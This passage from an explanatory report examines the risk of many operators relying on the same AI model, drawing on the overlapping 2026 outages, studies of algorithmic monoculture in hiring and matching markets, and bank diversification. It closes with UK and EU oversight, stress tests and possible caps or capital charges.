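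For shorter interruptions, a second host for the same model may be enough, but a smaller model from the same developer may not be. On 25 October, a half-hour incident affected five Claude models, from Mythos 5.1 to Haiku 5.5. Misleading errors can also prevent a gateway from switching services. On 2 June, a fault at OpenAI caused Codex requests to be rejected for about 50 minutes as though users had exceeded their limits. A gateway that only waited and retried would have stayed on the broken service.

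Using models from several developers may not guarantee that one is always working. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the developers' incident records and found that the three were affected together for 93 minutes, from 7:43 a.m. Pacific Time, when OpenAI's trouble began, to 9:16, when Anthropic's ended. But Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI put a fix in place at about 8:17 and later had a second period of errors, so ChatGPT may have worked normally for part of that time. The services also didn't fail for everyone. Anthropic, for example, reported a higher rate of errors.

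Google's Gemini probably wasn't among the services that went down. Users complained about it, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google had acknowledged no incident and that its cloud service history showed none.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to other companies that use its computers. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) points out that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, but neither company has said that Claude's problem began in Memphis. OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's problems. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions speculation that people who couldn't use Claude or Grok overloaded ChatGPT, but there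 is no direct evidence for this.

Coincidence is hard to rule out because the expected overlap depends on how often each service is disrupted. If each is disrupted 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three should be disrupted at once for about half a minute a year. At 5%, the overlap rises to over an hour a year.

The effect on an operator is much the same whatever the cause. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the university IT office's status page, lists problems that day with both OpenAI and Claude services. Ticong recommends testing a fallback by temporarily removing the main model and checking that staff can finish the same task without new permissions or rewritten prompts. The invoice company should also check that its second developer would accept twice the usual number of requests, since half the fleet might switch to it within minutes.

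### Bargaining power

An operator that can switch developers can better resist a price rise. Carlsson told IT Brew that AI companies usually subsidise their products, which makes agents cheap to adopt and may hide what they will cost later. He advises against long contracts and suggests that customers agree at the start how they can take their data, models and agents elsewhere.

The threat to leave is credible only if the other model already works. A tested standby is enough for this, so an operator doesn't have to split its daily work and lose a volume discount. The companies in the article give no figures for how much better the terms would be either, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

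### Two agents against sixteen

A second model can also improve results when several agents work on the same case. In 2026, *Harvard Business Review* repeated the claim that two diverse agents match sixteen identical ones. The claim comes from Yang and colleagues' experiment, which tested agents with different personas and also mixtures of models.

The experiments used three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven sets of questions. The agents either voted or debated for four rounds before giving an answer.

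| Agents | Accuracy with a vote | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 identical agents | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| 2 agents with different models and personas | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| 4 agents with different models only | 67.3% | 66.3% |

The two agents therefore differed in both model and persona. When only the models differed, it took four agents to outperform the sixteen, and when only the personas differed, it took eight agents with voting and twelve with debate.

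The comparison also uses a weak baseline, because the accuracy of the sixteen identical agents is an average over three fleets, one for each model. If those fleets scored 55%, 65% and 75%, the average would be 65%. A mixed pair that scored 68% would beat that average but do worse than the best model's fleet. An operator choosing a model needs to compare the mix with the best single model, and in Chen's tests combined models rarely beat it.

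The result sounds larger than it is because the last twelve of the sixteen identical agents added very little. Yang and colleagues found that groups of identical agents stop improving at about four. Larger groups of diverse agents did better, with a best average of 76.9% in votes and 77.4% in debates. The benefit of diversity was less predictable on questions that mainly test knowledge than on those that require several steps of reasoning.

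Yang and colleagues say further research is needed to show whether the result holds for larger models, closed commercial models and agents that use tools. The invoice company's agents could use tools and run on large, closed commercial models. Before paying for two models to read every invoice, the company would therefore have to compare the pair with its best single model on its own cases, at the same total cost.

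## Why do operators converge on one model, and could rules change that?

Operators converge on one model because each gains from using the most accurate one, while other people bear part of the harm when many operators fail together. Rules could change that incentive, but the measures that UK regulators described in April 2026 would mostly monitor the problem, and none would limit how many firms may depend on one model.

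Suppose ten companies of the same size buy from one supplier that can survive three missed payments in a day but not four. Each company can use the best model, which fails on one day in 1,000, or one of ten others, which fail independently on two days in 1,000. If all ten companies use the best model, all ten payments to the supplier fail on one day in 1,000. If each uses a different one of the other models, four or more payments fail on about one day in 300 million. But a company that gives up the best model doubles its own failures, while the supplier gets the benefit. A company that switches alone barely helps the supplier, because the other nine still fail together.

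### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

Using the same model can be harmful even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that two competing firms can both make worse hires because each chose the same, more accurate algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own private evaluator or buy a ranking from a vendor, which gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

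Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two who would add nothing. A private list ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The shared list is more accurate, and its figures are 70%, 15% and 15%.

If both firms use the shared list, one of them hires her unless the list ranks her third, so she finds a job 85% of the time. The two firms are equally likely to hire her, so each hires her 42.5% of the time.

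If both firms use private lists, whichever hires first gets her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm hires her 70% of the time, because its independent list puts her first in 60% of cases and just below the candidate who has already been hired in another 10%. She finds a job 60% + 40% × 0.7 = 88% of the time, so each firm's chance of hiring her is 44%.

| A firm's chance of hiring the best candidate | Rival uses its private list | Rival uses the shared list |
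|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private list | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the shared list | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the shared list whatever its rival does, so both choose it, and each ends up with 42.5% instead of 44%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

Both firms choose the shared list and end up worse off only if it is better than their private lists, but not too much better. In this example, that means it puts the best candidate first between about 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range, one firm would keep its private list, and above it, both firms gain from sharing.

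Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for any level of private accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent lists disagree about the top candidate, a list's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better if the rival used a less accurate list.

The proof starts with a shared list that is only as accurate as a private one. If the rival uses the shared list, a firm prefers its private list, because of the condition on first choices. As the shared list improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, switching to its private list would not change the firm's result, but it would do better if the rival switched too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the shared list then becomes slightly more accurate, using it is each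 firm's best choice, although both would do better if neither used it.

The loss can be small. It was about 4% in one of their examples with two firms, and in an example with three firms the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The conditions also fail for some patterns of error. Under one standard model of ranking, it makes no difference whether rivals share a list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

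The result matters most where operators compete for something scarce, such as job candidates, reliable borrowers or underpriced shares. The invoice company doesn't compete with anyone to read its own invoices, so it harms others mainly by failing at the same time as they do.

### Applicants can gain from a monoculture

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to many firms and lets applicants choose between offers. All the firms want the same applicants but can only estimate how good they are. In a monoculture the firms share one estimate of each applicant, and otherwise each firm makes its own independently.

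Firms do worse in a monoculture, and the gap is larger than in the two-firm model. With many independent firms, an applicant needs only one estimate above the common hiring cutoff to be hired. As long as extreme errors are rare enough, a better applicant's highest estimate almost always exceeds a weaker applicant's, so the market hires nearly all the strongest people. This can hold even if each firm's own estimate is much less accurate than the shared one.

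Applicants do better on average in a monoculture. The same number of people find work, since the number of jobs doesn't change, but anyone whose score passes the cutoff at one firm passes it at every firm and can take the job they want most. When firms score applicants independently, a successful applicant may get an offer only from their tenth choice.

A shared algorithm makes some strong applicants more likely to get their favourite job but less likely to get any job. If it underrates them, every firm rejects them, whereas at least one firm would almost certainly have made them an offer if firms had judged them independently. Independent estimates also help people who send many applications, which favours those who can afford more college application fees.

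This qualifies the simulation by Kim and colleagues in which about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model changes which applicants go without one but not how many. Peng and Garg assume that firms fill every position and agree about what makes a good applicant. They note that their results don't address racial or other biases that a shared algorithm could spread across a market.

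### Banks that diversify in the same way

In 2011 Beale, Rand, Nowak and colleagues described a similar conflict between individual and collective safety in banking. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money over many assets. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, the same losses can ruin them all together. Andrew Sheng, then chief adviser to China's banking regulator, calls this an important insight in the Harvard press release *A plan for better banking* (2011).

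Suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each asset has a 1% chance of losing 60% of its value in a year and a 0.2% chance of losing all of it, independently of the other asset. A bank fails if it loses at least half its money.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks split their money between the two assets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails | 1.2% | 0.41% |
| Chance that both banks fail | 0.014% | 0.41% |

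Splitting the money makes each bank safer because it can survive a 60% loss on one asset. But the two banks now always fail together, and the chance that both fail is nearly 30 times as high. A regulator should prefer different portfolios if the failure of both banks does more than about six times as much harm as the failure of one. Harm would have to grow much faster than the number of failures, which is plausible in banking because an economy can absorb isolated failures much more easily than many at once.

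Operators of AI agents can also diversify individually without making the economy more diverse. Suppose 300 companies each split their agents evenly among the same three models. If one model fails, every company loses a third of its agents. If each company had instead used a single model, with 100 companies on each, the same number of agents would fail, but all of them would be in 100 companies. Splitting is better if a company can keep working with two thirds of its agents, but worse if it can't, because all 300 companies would stop instead of 100.

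In both cases the economy depends on three models. If their failures have a correlation of 0.4, they are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent models, however carefully each company divides its work.

The number of models a company uses can also be a misleading measure of its resilience, because using several helps only if one can take over another's work. If the invoice company reads invoices with one model, checks bank details with a second and schedules payments with a third, a failure of any one of them can stop all payments. If each model fails independently on 1% of days, this happens on about 3% of days.

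### How concentrated is the use of AI?

The best-documented figures come from British finance. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked each of 118 firms to name its top three outside suppliers of models, data and cloud computing.

| | Top three suppliers' share of all those named in 2024 | Share in 2022 |
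|---|---|---|
| Models | 44% | 18% |
| Data | 33% | 25% |
| Cloud computing | 73% | somewhat higher than in 2024 |

These are shares of the supplier names that firms listed, not of the work that models do. If 100 firms each named three model suppliers, the top three would account for 132 of the 300 names. Anywhere from 44 to all 100 of the firms could depend on at least one of those three. A supplier that every firm used would still have only a third of the names.

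The survey also covers much more than AI agents. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models, accounted for 17% of uses, and only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The most common type was gradient boosting, a statistical method that firms can use to train models on their own data. Outside suppliers provided a third of uses, up from 17% in 2022.

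The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* lists critical third-party dependencies among the emerging systemic risks that policymakers are trying to manage. But the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still takes its adoption rate of around 75% from the 2024 survey. The Bank and the FCA planned another survey for 2026. To measure concentration properly, they would need to ask each firm how much work each model does and whether the firm has tested a replacement.

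### A new leader every seven weeks

Operators might choose a wider range of models if no model stays the best for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into an index of language models' capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader led for about seven weeks.

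These changes overstate the variety of suppliers. Some were between models from the same developer, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score, even one within the margin of error, as a change of leader. According to another analysis by Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, so one government's decision could affect all of them.

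Turnover spreads operators across several models only if they switch at different times. Suppose a new leader appears every seven weeks and each operator moves to the current leader every 28 weeks. If their switching dates are evenly spread, operators will be divided among about four recent models. If they all switch as soon as a new leader appears, they will always share one model, which will have been in service for at most seven weeks. A trigger that arises on one day in 200 has only about a 22% chance of appearing in seven weeks.

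The effort of rewriting prompts and repeating tests may therefore help the economy, because it keeps operators from all switching models at the same time. Gateways that make switching easy, or model names that always point to the latest version, make simultaneous switching more likely. Epoch AI's index measures what models can do, not who uses them, so it doesn't show whether operators more often switch together or at different times.

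Turnover also suggests that the best model's advantage is often small. In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, considers a claim that the leader's edge has shrunk from 26% to 6%, and argues that if so, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. When two models are this close, an operator gives up little overall capability by choosing the less popular one, though the difference may be larger on its own invoices.

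### Disclosure and oversight of critical suppliers

A supervisor can't measure dependence on a model if firms don't know which model they use. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood their AI, largely because it came from outside suppliers. Firms also expected "hidden" models, embedded in other products, to be among the fastest-growing risks. The invoice company might buy fraud detection from one vendor and document reading from another without realising that both run on the same model.

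A rule could require vendors to name the underlying model and version. If this information went only to a supervisor, the supervisor could still count how many firms depend on each model, and attackers would learn less than they would from a public list. The AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA set up with industry, is studying concentration among model suppliers and planned to report in 2026.

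Under the UK's existing critical third parties regime, the Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the financial regulators oversee them. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability replied on 1 April that the Treasury had not yet designated anyone but was gathering evidence (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

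The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers in a similar way. It also requires financial firms to consider concentration risk before they sign contracts for important functions. But each firm assesses its own dependence, so 300 firms could all judge their arrangements acceptable while relying on the same three models.

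Oversight of this kind may make a supplier less likely to fail, but it doesn't reduce the number of firms that would fail with it. The UK regime covers failures and disruptions of a supplier's services, which clearly include outages. It is less clear how supervisors would treat a model that keeps answering but misreads every invoice.

### Stress tests

A supervisor can use a stress test to find problems that no firm could find alone. It could ask every firm what it would do if a particular model became unavailable for three days, then combine the answers. If 100 firms all plan to switch to the same backup model, its developer may not have the capacity to serve them all at once, even if each firm has tested the switch successfully. A different test could assume that the model keeps running but approves payments it should stop.

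The Treasury Committee also called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden agrees that stress tests are valuable but rejects the committee's charge that the Bank is taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. With counterparts abroad, it is also simulating markets to learn when trading agents might all buy or sell together, and whether giving them different objectives could prevent this. Breeden doesn't describe a test in which many firms lose the same model at once.

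The Bank's Financial Policy Committee sees no evidence that firms have yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatens the financial system. It expects the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly, and has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

### Caps, public contracts and capital charges

A government could act more directly by capping the share of firms that use one model, or it could start with its own contracts. If ten public agencies score the same bids by the same criteria, they will probably all choose the same supplier. A limit of four contracts per supplier would mean using at least three suppliers, but six of the agencies would get a lower-scoring product.

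A charge leaves firms more choice than a cap. Banks must fund part of their business with capital, which is their owners' money and can absorb losses. A supervisor could require more capital from banks that depend on widely used models, so that each bank bears some of the cost it creates for others. Beale suggested in 2011 that capital requirements for systemic risk could help avoid another banking crisis if regulators set them sensibly.

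The hiring example shows how a charge could work. Suppose the best candidate is worth £100,000 to either firm, and using the shared list costs an extra £3,000. If one firm uses the shared list, the other now does better with its private one. The chance that one of them hires her is then 91%, compared with 85% if both use the shared list and 88% if both use private lists. A ban on the shared list would prevent this mixture, which is the best outcome.

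Setting the right charge is difficult. Both firms would still choose the shared list if the charge were below £2,000, and neither would if it were above £6,500. A supervisor of AI agents would need to know how often models fail together and how much harm this does. An individual operator can hardly estimate either, but a supervisor could collect incident reports from many firms and so have more evidence than any one of them. Breeden's letter proposes neither a capital charge for shared models nor a cap on a supplier's share.

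### Worse models and diversity in name only

Caps and charges would push some operators towards worse models. For the invoice company, giving half the work to a slightly worse model meant 100 extra mistakes a day. If a cap had the same effect on 1,000 such companies, they would make 100,000 more mistakes a day to protect against a failure that might never happen. They would make even more if they had to use a much weaker model. Epoch AI finds that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. They scored an average of 8 points lower on Epoch's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

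Operators could also satisfy a rule without making their fleets more diverse. Two vendors may sell the same underlying model under different names, or two developers may make models that fail on the same cases. Like careful operators, supervisors would therefore do better to test models for joint failures than to count developers.

Regulation can reduce diversity. *A simulation of the insurance industry* examines insurers' reliance on similar risk models under Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules. If a supervisor approves each model individually and approval is expensive, only a few developers may apply. Firms may also see an officially supervised supplier as the safe choice and switch to it.

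Regulators would also struggle to keep rules for individual models up to date. UK regulators published their final rules for critical suppliers in November 2024, and 17 months later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. At the average pace since early 2024, the lead on Epoch AI's index would have changed about ten times in those 17 months. Rules that apply to developers or cloud companies would last longer, but they would not account for differences between models from the same developer.
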